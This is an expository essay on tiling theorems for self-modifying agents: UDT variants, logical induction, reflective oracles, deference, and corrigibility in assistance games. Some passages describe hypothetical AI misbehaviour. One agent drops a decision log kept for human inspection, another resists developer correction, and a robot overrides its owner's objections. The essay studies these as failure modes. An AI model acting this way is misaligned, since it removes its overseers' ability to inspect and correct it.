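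$$\pi^*(o) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a} \; E(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a).$$

The condition inside the expectation means "my response to $o$ is $a$". UDT 1.1 instead picks the best complete policy:

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi} \; E(u \mid \pi^* = \pi).$$

Dai made the change in 2010 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button, forgets doing so, and then has to press one again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other press is red, then pressing red is worth $4 in expectation and pressing green only $2. Red looks better whenever that chance is above two-thirds. If the agent is this pessimistic at both presses, it presses red twice, which confirms its pessimism. UDT 1.1 compares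 all four plans for the two presses and presses green twice. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent's selves at successive times punish each other, yet the pattern is stable.

UDT 1.1 tiles almost by definition. Demski and colleagues assume only *Policy Fairness*, which means that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior after any rewrites take effect. For every policy that includes a rewrite, there is another in which the agent pretends to rewrite itself and then acts as the rewritten version would. Both policies produce the same outward behavior, so they have the same value, and the agent never strictly prefers the one with the rewrite.

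The authors found this theorem unsatisfying. A single, infeasibly large calculation settles every response, so the agent has no later decisions to trust. UDT 1.0 is more promising because an agent using it makes each choice while uncertain about the others.

Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumed *Policy Coordination*, which requires that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. The proof replaces the rewrites in the agent's policy with pretenses. The resulting policy is as good as the original, so each pretense must look as good as the rewrite it replaces. But they point out that such an agent trusts itself only because they assumed it believes its own decisions are good. They wanted a proof in which the agent reasons about how it decides.

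### The main theorem

Suppose the agent observes $o$ and could respond with an action $m$ that rewrites its code, so that on another observation $o'$ it will do $b$. Write $V(a)$ for its expected utility, under its prior, if its response to $o$ is $a$. Write $V(a, b)$ for the same quantity if, in addition, its response to $o'$ is $b$. Let $N$ be the set of ordinary actions, which rewrite nothing. The theorem is that for every such $m$,

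$$V(m) \le \max_{a \in N} V(a).$$

In words, some ordinary action is always at least as good as the rewrite. The paper lists five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: $m$ changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, which is not $o$ itself, and the response it forces is not another rewrite.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: $V(m) = V(\hat m, b)$, where $\hat m$ is an ordinary action that looks just like $m$ from outside. A robot might pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits, for example. The real rewrite is worth the same as the pretense would be if the agent were going to do $b$ anyway.
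- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: Take every pair made up of an ordinary response to $o$ and any response to $o'$, and let $J$ be the statement "my response to $o'$ is the one in the best pair". Then $\max_{a \in N} V(a, J)$ is at least as high as the value of the best pair. The agent may not know which action $J$ refers to, but it expects to do as well as if it did.
- *Action Coordination*: Let $D$ be the statement "my response to $o'$ is the one that looks best on its own", which is how UDT 1.0 chooses. The agent is certain that $J$ and $D$ refer to the same action.
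- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: The agent is certain that $D$ is true, though it may not know which action that will turn out to be.

The proof is a chain of comparisons:

1. $V(m) = V(\hat m, b)$, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. $V(\hat m, b) \le \max_{a \in N} V(a, b)$, because $\hat m$ is one of the actions in $N$.
3. $\max_{a \in N} V(a, b) \le \max_{a \in N,\, b'} V(a, b')$, because $b$ is one of the possible responses to $o'$.
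4. $\max_{a \in N,\, b'} V(a, b') \le \max_{a \in N} V(a, J)$, by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. $\max_{a \in N} V(a, J) = \max_{a \in N} V(a, D)$, by Action Coordination.
6. $\max_{a \in N} V(a, D) = \max_{a \in N} V(a)$, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

In the mugging with the $1 rewrite, $\hat m$ is paying the $1 but leaving the code alone. Both sides of line 1 equal $44. Keeping the dollar raises the value to $45, where it stays for the rest of the chain, because paying Omega is both part of the best pair and the best response on its own. For the updating agent, the chain breaks at line 6 because the agent knows it will refuse Omega. Keeping its code is therefore worth $0, and it does better by paying $1 for the rewrite.

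### What goes wrong without each assumption

Without Fine-Grained Fairness, the environment could reward an agent just for rewriting itself. If Omega gave an extra $50 to any agent with altered code, the $1 rewrite would be worth $94 and a UDT agent would buy it. Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption, since otherwise the environment could punish tiling. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) used a similar assumption, that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its self-modifications.

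The assumption is stronger than it looks, because UDT treats its own actions partly as evidence. For example, an agent might know that it will later play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The two are in identical states now but will have seen different things by the time they play. If the agent rewrites itself now so that it will cooperate, that is strong evidence that the copy is doing the same, while a later decision to cooperate would be weaker evidence. The agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself now, and line 1 fails even though nobody is rewarding or punishing agents for their code.

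Limited Self-Modification restricts the proof to two observations. If one rewrite could change many responses or trigger further rewrites, the agent would be comparing whole plans, and it could use such a rewrite to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

The button game shows why the theorem needs Action Coordination. Suppose that at the first press the agent can choose to press green and rewrite itself to press green again, which is worth $10. If the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its second press will be red, an ordinary press is worth at most $4, so it strictly prefers the rewrite. Action Coordination excludes this case because green belongs to the best pair while red looks best on its own. If the agent put the chance of red below two-thirds, the assumption would hold. An earlier version of the theorem, now in an appendix, required that learning one response never change which other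 response is best. The button game violates that condition whatever the agent believes, so the newer assumption is an improvement. But it still excludes coordination problems and does not show how an agent could solve them.

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding of the five assumptions. Suppose the agent has worked out that paying Omega is worth $45, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its later calculation will come out the other way. Relying on that calculation is then worth 0.9 × $45 = $40.50, less than the $44 it gets by fixing the answer now. The agent pays for the rewrite because it doubts its later arithmetic, even though it trusts its later goals. A logically omniscient agent would not have this doubt, because it already knows how every calculation comes out. The paper does not list omniscience among its assumptions, but *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith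 in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up that tries to do without it, lists omniscience and a coherent prior as premises of the theorem.

The last two lines of the proof need coherence because they use the rule that conditioning on something already certain changes nothing. An agent whose probabilities don't obey the usual laws could break that rule. The prior must also cover the agent's own expectations, since $J$ and $D$ are statements about what the agent would calculate. Demski and colleagues count this as a weakness because they don't build the theorem on a worked-out system for such self-reference.

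These premises are also in tension. An omniscient agent that knows its own decision rule can work out what it will do, so it runs into Emmy's problem of dividing by zero when it evaluates any other action. A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random so that every action has a nonzero probability. But an agent that explores does not always take the best action. An earlier post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, warned that its own tiling argument fails with exploration steps for that reason.

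The proof therefore needs an agent that doesn't know what it will choose but knows exactly how good the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. That seems right, since Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to win without being able to put an exact value on its next move. The theorem lets an agent trust a choice it has not yet made, based on how it will make that choice, but does not explain where the agent's confidence in the outcome comes from.

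### Actions that might disrupt the agent

The first paper divides actions into rewrites, which change the code in a known way and always work, and all other actions, which leave the code alone. The authors were uneasy about this and noted that their formalism makes every self-modification certain to succeed. Real machines don't fit this division. A software update can fail halfway, and a robot that wades through water to save time may short its circuits.

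Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he published through the 2025 Iliad conference, drops the separate class and treats every action as having some chance, by the agent's own estimate, of disrupting its computation. Suppose a robot expects to earn 100 if its computation stays intact and 40 if it is disrupted. A shortcut with a 2 percent chance of disruption lowers its expected earnings by 1.2, so the robot should take the shortcut if it gains more than that by doing so. A robot that fully trusts its later self may therefore still risk damaging it. This means a tiling result for such agents cannot depend on whether they avoid every action that might change them. It has to separate the loss caused by disruption from whatever else the action achieves.

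The other new element came from Scott Garrabrant, who cowrote *Embedded Agency*. According to working notes that Demski posted as abramdemski (2025), Garrabrant heard him speak at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University and became excited about improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. In the button game, if the agent could leave itself a message reading "I pressed green", and believed the message on finding it, then at the second press green would be worth $10 and red would be worth nothing. Messages could thus let the agent produce the coordination that the first paper had to assume, if it has grounds for believing them.

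Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal one, partly while testing how much an AI system could help with the details. He considers the 2025 paper an incremental improvement on the first paper, and says the main step between them is this change in how an action can affect the agent. The change makes the model of self-modification more realistic, but does not by itself reduce how much the agent has to know about the value of its later choices.

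### The people and the review

The four participants in the AI Safety Camp project were Norman Hsia, Hanna Gábor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. Hsia and Rapoport became coauthors of *Understanding Trust*, and Gábor and Malov commented on an earlier draft. Because that draft predated the camp, Demski counts the paper as both an input to the project and one of its outputs. The group met on Thursdays, sometimes with a few outsiders, and gave a public overview of its work in late April 2025.

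Demski recorded most of the meetings so he could publish videos explaining the research agenda. The work went slowly because he dislikes listening to himself talk and found the editing hard. When he reported on the project in January 2026, he had put two nearly unedited videos online and said more would follow soon. By then, grants and donations were covering his research.

*Understanding Trust* was one of nine workshop papers in the first issue of the conference's proceedings. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, the organizers, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), were satisfied with the overall quality of the papers but critical of their own process. It had taken more than eight months, and they had assigned each submitter two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Publication there therefore adds little assurance about the theorems. A reader can check the short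 proofs in an afternoon, but it is harder to judge whether the assumptions are the right ones, and specialist reviewers might have pressed that question further.

### Whether "no strict preference" is enough

The theorem allows ties. If the rewrite in the mugging is free, a UDT agent values both options at $45 and may choose either. That tie is harmless because the rewrite only makes the agent do what it would have done anyway, but other ties may not be. Suppose developers set up an agent to log its decisions for people to inspect, but its utility doesn't depend on the log. A rewrite that stops the logging scores the same as leaving it in place, so the theorem permits it. The agent could also stop logging without a rewrite. Only the agent's way of pursuing its utility tiles, so a safety measure is secure only if the agent expects to lose utility by dropping it.

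One way to settle ties is to require a definite gain before any rewrite. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has this rule, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) finds it reasonable, since there is no point in self-modifying for no improvement. The rule works as long as the agent's estimates are exact. If the agent's trust in its later choices falls short by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the calculation in the follow-up on omniscience shows that the error passes through the proof without growing, and a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary action by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof therefore tolerates small errors, but the agent's behavior is still a concern. An agent that maximizes expected utility acts on any advantage, however small, and a rewrite that gains it almost nothing could do great harm to other people.

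A fixed penalty of more than $\varepsilon$ for each self-modification would make the agent prefer the best ordinary action again, even when the two options would otherwise tie exactly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* considered punishing self-modification through the utility function and found it unnecessary for the idealized agents in that paper. An agent that makes mistakes needs it more. But a penalty also discourages useful self-improvement, and it may be hard to write a utility function that exempts only the harmless changes. If the penalty applied to any change in the agent's code, whoever made it, the agent would also have a reason to resist correction by its developers. Demski and colleagues want an AI system neither to encourage nor to prevent human attempts to modify it, and indifference to change is closer to that than a strong dislike of it.

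The limit on rewrites is a bigger gap than the ties. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives its agents unlimited power to change themselves, because worst-case results for such agents also hold for more limited ones. But a guarantee about rewrites that change a single response does not cover an agent that replaces its whole decision procedure with a smarter one, the case that first made people worry about successors. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax the restriction considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. A learning agent can't find out whether a permanent change was a good idea, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

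Finally, the theorem holds for any utility function. An agent with a harmful goal has no more reason to rewrite itself than one with a good goal, so a developer's mistake about the goal would be stable too. Self-trust settles whether an agent is content with its own later decisions, but people need to know whether *they* would be content with them. Demski has since moved toward that second question. On his MATS page, he says that he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now models agents that do update on what they learn. One reasoning process represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and he wants to know when the first should trust the second.

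## Trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

With logical omniscience, the agent in the UDT 1.0 theorem knows what its later choices will be worth, but it also knows far too much else. Suppose a successor will turn left if the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is even and right if it is odd. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to explain what ordinary probability theory leaves out. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a logical consequence of $1+1=2$, so the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that $1+1=2$. The agent therefore knows that the successor will turn right. It can likewise predict any successor whose code it has read, however long the successor's computation takes. Even if the agent doesn't know what the successor will observe, it can list in advance the successor's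 response to every possible observation.

An agent with a list of its successor's responses does not need to trust the successor, because it can inspect each response. A tiling theorem about this agent can be correct without solving Vingean reflection, since it shows only that the agent would not change a plan it can already read in full.

### Oracles that foresee everything

Perfect foresight also leads to contradictions when two agents have it about each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and can work out each other's move. If the first is going to play heads, the second will play tails, but then the first should have played tails. No pair of moves is consistent, because the loser could always have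 won by switching. If each program tries to simulate the other, neither simulation finishes.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by giving the programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A program asks it whether some program $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. The oracle is called reflective because $M$ may consult the same oracle. For example, a program might ask whether it will itself return 1 with probability greater than ½, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes half the time. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where the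 oracle is allowed to answer at random.

To choose between two actions with expected utilities $u_0$ and $u_1$, both between 0 and 1, an agent can write a program that returns 1 with probability $(u_1 - u_0 + 1)/2$ and ask the oracle whether that probability is more than ½. With $u_0 = 0.6$ and $u_1 = 0.8$, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. When several such agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, each plays heads half the time.

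The oracle also lets an agent learn the probability of any successor's action to any precision. The agent can ask whether the probability is above ½, then above ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to within a thousandth. This works even if the successor is far more capable than the agent, and leaves the agent uncertain only about coin flips. Demski rejected reflective oracles because they give agents this foresight.

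*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proved that at least one of the oracles is limit computable, which brought them somewhat closer to real computation. A program can produce better and better approximations to that oracle's answers, but it can never determine how close they are, so the result is little help to an agent that has to decide about a successor by a deadline.

### A market in unproved sentences

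Logical induction is designed for an agent that must assign probabilities before it finishes its calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30 percent. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The inductor sets new prices every day, usually long before the relevant proofs appear.

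A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares that a computer can work out in polynomial time, so the time needed on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. It exploits the market if it can make unbounded gains while risking only a bounded loss, counting every outcome that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. Suppose that there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of $\pi$, and that shares in "the $n$th digit is a 7" keep selling for 5 cents. A trader that buys one share a day collects $1 about one day in ten and makes an average profit of 5 cents a day, without end. The price in a logical inductor therefore has to approach 10 cents.

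Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and merges them into one combined trader. On day $n$ it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain never exceeds one dollar. Such prices always exist because traders have to respond smoothly to price changes. For example, a trader who would buy at a low price and sell at a high one does neither at some price in between. The algorithm is much too slow to be practical, and most of its guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how long they take to apply.

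Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests applying a logical inductor's probabilities to programs that read each other's code. FairBot, one such program, either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or does not, but an inductor could assign a probability to that cooperation while the search for a proof is still running. An agent considering a successor also needs probabilities for what the successor will do, because it cannot run the successor's computations to the end.

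### Trust in later beliefs

The inductor's own prices are the results of a computation, so it can also hold opinions about them. In the limit, its price for a sentence today equals the price it expects to give the sentence later. It never prices a sentence at 30 cents while expecting to price it at 80 cents tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a self-trust theorem, which says roughly that

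$$E_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p.$$

Here $\varphi$ counts as 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and $\gtrsim$ means "at least as large in the limit". For example, the inductor might assign a sentence a probability of 30 percent today, but at least 95 percent conditional on later assigning that sentence more than 95 percent.

The inductor should not defer to its later prices in every case. Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, $\varphi$ is false. This is predictable, so the inductor should not defer to that price. The exact theorem allows for this case by replacing the sharp condition "greater than $p$" with one that takes effect gradually around $p$.

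For beliefs, this is real Vingean reflection. The inductor relies on later prices that it cannot yet calculate because more computation will have gone into them. It also has a weaker form of the confidence that the Löbian obstacle rules out for an agent that relies on proofs. For any computable function $f$, an inductor working from the axioms of arithmetic becomes confident that no proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols derives a contradiction from them, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent.

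The theorem doesn't determine which successor an agent should choose. It compares an inductor's prices with the same inductor's later prices, so an agent that replaces its inductor with a different program loses the guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. To choose a successor, an agent has to estimate its utility both with the new program and without it, and only one of the two will happen. Bets on the other are never settled, so nothing pushes that estimate toward the truth, and it may be worthless even if the agent's beliefs about $\pi$ are excellent.

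Combining logical induction with UDT is harder still. UDT relies on the agent's original prior, but an inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act as if it had updated on its later calculations whenever that is to its advantage. To do this, the agent must consider every state of belief it might reach, but a sentence listing all its current prices is longer than any sentence it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a version of logical induction, called Bayesian Logical Induction, with additional rules for these long sentences. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier developed a form of UDT for inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Demski and his coauthors conjecture that a few more conditions on the agent's beliefs would be enough for such a theorem.

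### Eisenstat's tiling result

Demski credits Eisenstat with the existing limited tiling result for decisions based on logical induction. In this result, an agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn. The agent's utility is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices, with more distant choices mattering less. On each turn, the inductor estimates the utility of each action, assuming the agent will keep choosing by its usual method afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate.

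The theorem compares carrying on like this with handing the next $c$ choices to some other program $B$. For any fixed $c$, and under an assumption about the agent's estimates described below,

$$E_t\,U(\text{own choices}) \gtrsim E_t\,U(B\text{'s choices for } c \text{ turns, then own choices}).$$

Utility is rescaled on each turn so that the comparison doesn't become trivial as later choices matter less. The proof moves forward one turn at a time. On the current turn, the agent's own choice looks at least as good as $B$'s because the agent picks whatever looks best. For the next turn, the agent uses the fact that its current estimate equals the estimate it expects to have then. It will again pick whatever looks best on that turn, even if it has just followed $B$, so it can rely now on a choice it has not yet worked out.

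The agent doesn't have to predict itself, but it has to predict $B$ completely. $B$'s actions must be computable in advance in polynomial time, so they can't depend on the inductor's future prices. $B$ therefore can't be another agent of the same kind, or a smarter one. Eisenstat's theorem gives the agent a reason not to hand control to a simpler program, but it doesn't cover when to hand control to a more capable one, which is the subject of Vingean reflection.

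The fixed number of turns is another restriction. The proof assumes that the agent's value for "whatever I do next" matches its value for the action it will actually take, even if someone has tampered with its last $c$ choices. Ten binary choices give 1,024 possible histories, and the assumption has to hold for each. If $c$ grew with time, the agent would need accurate values for more and more histories, and each new one might take longer to become accurate than the last, so they might never all be accurate at the same time. The agent also has little experience of histories it would not have chosen. Finally, utility depends only on the actions, so the model cannot represent Omega, whose payment depends on predicting the agent, and it therefore excludes the problems that UDT was invented to solve.

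*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tried to relax the requirement that the agent predict its rival. Its argument requires only the agent's later self to know what the rival program would do next, because that later self can then copy the move without giving up its own way of choosing. In the post's example, an agent earns a reward for a dance whose steps it only half remembers, and another program knows the steps. The agent would do well to turn itself into that program, unless it can compute each step when it is needed and perform it. This removes the need to plan far ahead, but it doesn't help with a more intelligent successor, because the agent often cannot compute that successor's next move. The proof also depends on exact equalities that hold for logical inductors only in the limit.

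### Replacing omniscience with experience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note, tries to remove the assumption of omniscience from the UDT 1.0 theorem itself. It takes its method from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which develops a theory of choice for agents that cannot carry out every relevant computation. In this theory, an agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which gives a recommended action and an estimate of its reward. The agent has to test hypotheses whose estimates are higher than its own, and its own estimates must not be too high on average.

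The note puts such an agent in the same two situations in every round. Each pair of responses has a fixed average reward, and the agent learns the table of rewards by playing. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the amount by which its choice in round $t$ falls short of the best pair, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \rightarrow 0.$$

An average loss that goes to zero is a much weaker guarantee than knowing the right answer. Suppose the agent plays the button game repeatedly and presses red twice, losing $5, in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,024 rounds it has made 11 mistakes, and its average loss is about 5 cents a round. After about a million rounds it has made 21, and the average is about a hundredth of a cent. The average goes to zero even though the mistakes never stop. That is good performance in a repeated game with small stakes, but an agent may hand over to a successor only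 once, and it could do so in one of the bad rounds.

The main argument also has a gap. It adds up several errors and claims that each vanishes on average. One of these errors is the agent's probability that it has failed to choose the best action, given that it takes some action $a$. The theorem uses the largest such probability over all ordinary actions. But taking an inferior action is a failure to choose the best one, so for any inferior $a$ this probability approaches 1 as the agent learns which action is best. Because utility in the note runs from 0 to 1, an error of 1 leaves no guarantee. The lemma that should make this error vanish applies only to actions whose probability stays above zero, and a successful learner stops taking inferior actions. The proof may be repairable, because only the action with the highest estimate matters, but the repair would have to show that the agent keeps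 taking that action.

The note also claims that its condition on the agent's learning is necessary for tiling. The proof shows only that, without the condition, an upper limit on the gain from rewriting need not shrink. The gain itself could still be zero, so the proof does not establish that the condition is necessary.

A different version of the theorem avoids the faulty step. Its agent commits to trying every pair of responses repeatedly, though less and less often, and so learns the whole table. By the fairness assumption, a rewrite is worth exactly as much as one of the pairs in the table, so it can't be worth more than the best pair. The average value of the agent's own choices approaches the value of the best pair, so the average advantage of a rewrite goes to zero. The central comparison is sound, provided that the rewards never change and the rewrite changes only one response.

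However, this agent trusts its rewritten self only because it has already tried everything the rewritten self could do. With two situations and ten possible responses to each, there are 100 plans to try, but with 20 situations there are $10^{20}$, and some of them may be too dangerous to try even once. The note also requires the rewritten agent to keep the same inductor. It leaves open what happens if the successor has its own inductor, as is usually the case when people build an AI system.

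### When one inductor should defer to another

Demski and the researchers he mentors through MATS model human progress and AI progress as two reasoning processes, each a separate logical inductor. Both keep learning, and neither knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Because these agents update on what they learn, they don't have to be guided by their poor early beliefs, whereas an inductor following UDT would.

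*What comes with cheap math?*, a post about the project, describes the method as carrying over results from *Deference Done Better*, a philosophy paper about deferring to experts. The usual rule, called Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probability as one's own. *Deference Done Better* proposes a weaker principle called Trust, under which one's estimate of a quantity, given that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, should also be at least $t$. The inductor's self-trust theorem has the same form, with a later self in place of the expert. In a comment, Kenny2, a professor of logic and philosophy of science, praised the principle for describing how two people's probabilities are related when one person would rather use the other's than their own.

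Suppose people have to decide whether to approve a new type of bridge. Approval is worth 10 if the design is sound and −20 if it is not, and rejection is worth 0. They think there is a 60 percent chance that the design is sound, so approval is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and on their own they would reject it. They could instead let an AI system decide by the same payoffs. The AI will approve if its own probability is above two-thirds. People expect its probability to be either 90 percent or 30 percent, and they consider the two equally likely. Whether they should defer depends on what they would believe in each case:

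| People's view of the AI | Chance the design is sound if the AI's probability is 90% | Chance the design is sound if the AI's probability is 30% | Value of letting the AI decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 30% | 3.5 |
| Too cautious | 95% | 25% | 4.25 |
| Overconfident | 65% | 55% | −0.25 |

In the first row, the AI approves half the time, and each approval is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so deferring is worth 3.5. People do better by deferring even though they can't predict whether the AI will approve the bridge. In the second row, they would not adopt the AI's probabilities as their own, so Reflection fails, but Trust holds and deferring is worth even more. In the last row, they should keep the decision. The AI's average probability matches theirs at 60 percent in every row, so agreeing with an AI on average is not enough reason to defer to it.

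A logical inductor could learn from the AI's record which row applies. Suppose it has access to the AI's probabilities, and the AI assigns 90 percent to each of a long series of statements that the inductor prices at 60 cents. If nine out of ten are true, a trader who buys them makes an average profit of 30 cents a share. No trader can keep profiting like this forever against a logical inductor, so its prices will move toward the AI's probabilities if the answers arrive soon enough. The human side doesn't have to follow any of the AI's reasoning. This is close to what Vingean reflection requires, and it resembles how people come to rely on a doctor or a weather forecast.

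The argument is weakest for questions whose answers arrive late or never, because a share in such a question doesn't pay out in time to correct the price. An inductor with a good record on bridges can therefore still have inaccurate beliefs about whether the AI's next successor will be safe. An AI that is accurate only when people can check it has the same record as one that is always accurate. Even on questions that people can check, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and a disaster could come first. The bridge example also assumes that the AI decides by people's payoffs and that people know those payoffs.

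## Trust when values and concepts are not fixed in advance

The AI in the bridge example decided by people's payoffs and used the word "sound" in the same sense as they did. The tiling theorems assume the same advantages. In the UDT 1.0 theorem, the agent maximizes the same utility function before and after any rewrite, so it only has to trust how its successor chooses. People who hand decisions to an AI system lack these advantages. They have never written down everything they value, and they haven't finished working it out. They also disagree with one another, and the AI may describe the world in concepts that don't match theirs.

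### Values the AI has to learn

In an assistance game, the AI does not start out knowing the values it serves. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes one version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and a robot both try to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from the person's behavior. Because both of them know this, the person may also do things just to teach the robot.

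Suppose a robot tidying a study finds a stack of papers. It estimates a 70 percent chance that they are rubbish, in which case shredding them is worth 5 to the owner, and a 30 percent chance that the owner needs them, in which case shredding them is worth −20. Shredding them at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5. Announcing the plan and letting the owner veto it has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, because the owner will veto it only if they need the papers. The robot therefore prefers to be open to correction, even though nobody programmed that preference into it.

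The preference can disappear as the robot learns. Suppose it becomes 99 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, and it knows that the owner mistakenly rescues rubbish one time in 20. Asking first is now worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 5 ≈ 4.70, while shredding at once is worth 4.75, so the robot doesn't ask. That is the right decision if the 99 percent is accurate. But the robot may have scanned every page and assumed that only the information matters, when the owner wants to keep a dead parent's handwriting. A value the robot never listed as a possibility has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, so the robot will treat any objection as a mistake.

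Open-minded updatelessness is meant to handle omissions like this one. Ordinary UDT keeps to the original prior even if that prior leaves out something important. When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it adds that possibility to its prior with the probability it would have assigned at the start, then chooses its policy by the amended prior.

In the counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent might see heads and only then realize that Omega could be a swindler who always reports heads and never pays. Let $p$ be the probability the agent would have given to a swindler if it had thought of one beforehand. A policy of paying is worth $(1-p) \times 45 - p \times 10$ dollars, so the agent should pay if $p$ is below 9/11 (about 82 percent). Ordinary UDT pays whatever the value of $p$ because its prior contains no swindlers, and an updating agent always refuses. The open-minded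 agent allows for swindlers without abandoning its policy about the coin. It isn't obvious how an agent should estimate $p$, since it has to guess what it would have believed before a stranger asked it for money.

Demski wants to combine the two ideas. Assistance games require the person to know their own values, but he would like a model in which an AI serves people who are still unsure of theirs. He suspects that such a model would offer a clear solution to corrigibility.

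The study gives a way to test his suspicion. When the owner objects, an open-minded robot can consider that the owner cares about something missing from its list, perhaps something the owner can't yet put into words. Giving in to a mistaken objection loses 5 units of value and overriding a sound one loses 20, so the robot should stop if there is more than a 20 percent chance that the objection is sound. A robot with a fixed list might put that chance at zero, a defect that open-mindedness repairs by allowing a higher estimate.

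However, nothing in the combination keeps the chance above 20 percent. After ten years of watching the owner rescue junk, the robot may reasonably put the chance at 5 percent and start shredding despite the owner's protests. Updatelessness doesn't prevent this, because in a household with no Omega to reward or punish policies, the best policy by the original prior also obeys early objections and overrides later ones.

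The robot also needs a rule for which new considerations to accept. If it gave weight to every suggestion, a visitor could change its behavior by proposing that the owner secretly wants the house painted black. The robot may also shred the papers before anyone raises the possibility it missed. The combination gives an AI system a reason to accept correction while it thinks its understanding of human values may be incomplete. It helps much less when the system is wrongly confident that its understanding is complete, which is when people most need corrigibility.

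### Several people and one machine

An AI system that serves several people also has to decide how much weight to give each person's values. Critch considers two players who jointly build a machine to act for them. A standard proposal, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, is to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch proved that this can fail when the players have different beliefs.

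His aim is a Pareto optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one player without making it worse for the other. Suppose the machine has taken actions $a$ and received observations $o$. Write $P_j(o \mid \text{do}(a))$ for the probability that player $j$ would have given to those observations if the machine took those actions, and $E_j[U_j]$ for the utility that player $j$ would now expect from the machine's next action. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, every action it takes maximizes

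$$w_1\,P_1(o \mid \text{do}(a))\,E_1[U_1] + w_2\,P_2(o \mid \text{do}(a))\,E_2[U_2].$$

The machine evaluates each player's interests using that player's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the player who better predicted the machine's observations.

In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. With equal fixed weights, the robot always halves the cake, which is worth 20 to each of them. With Critch's rule and equal starting weights, Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's if the cake looks red, so she gets all of it, and Bob gets all of it if it looks green. Beforehand, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both would want to rewrite a robot that used fixed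 weights.

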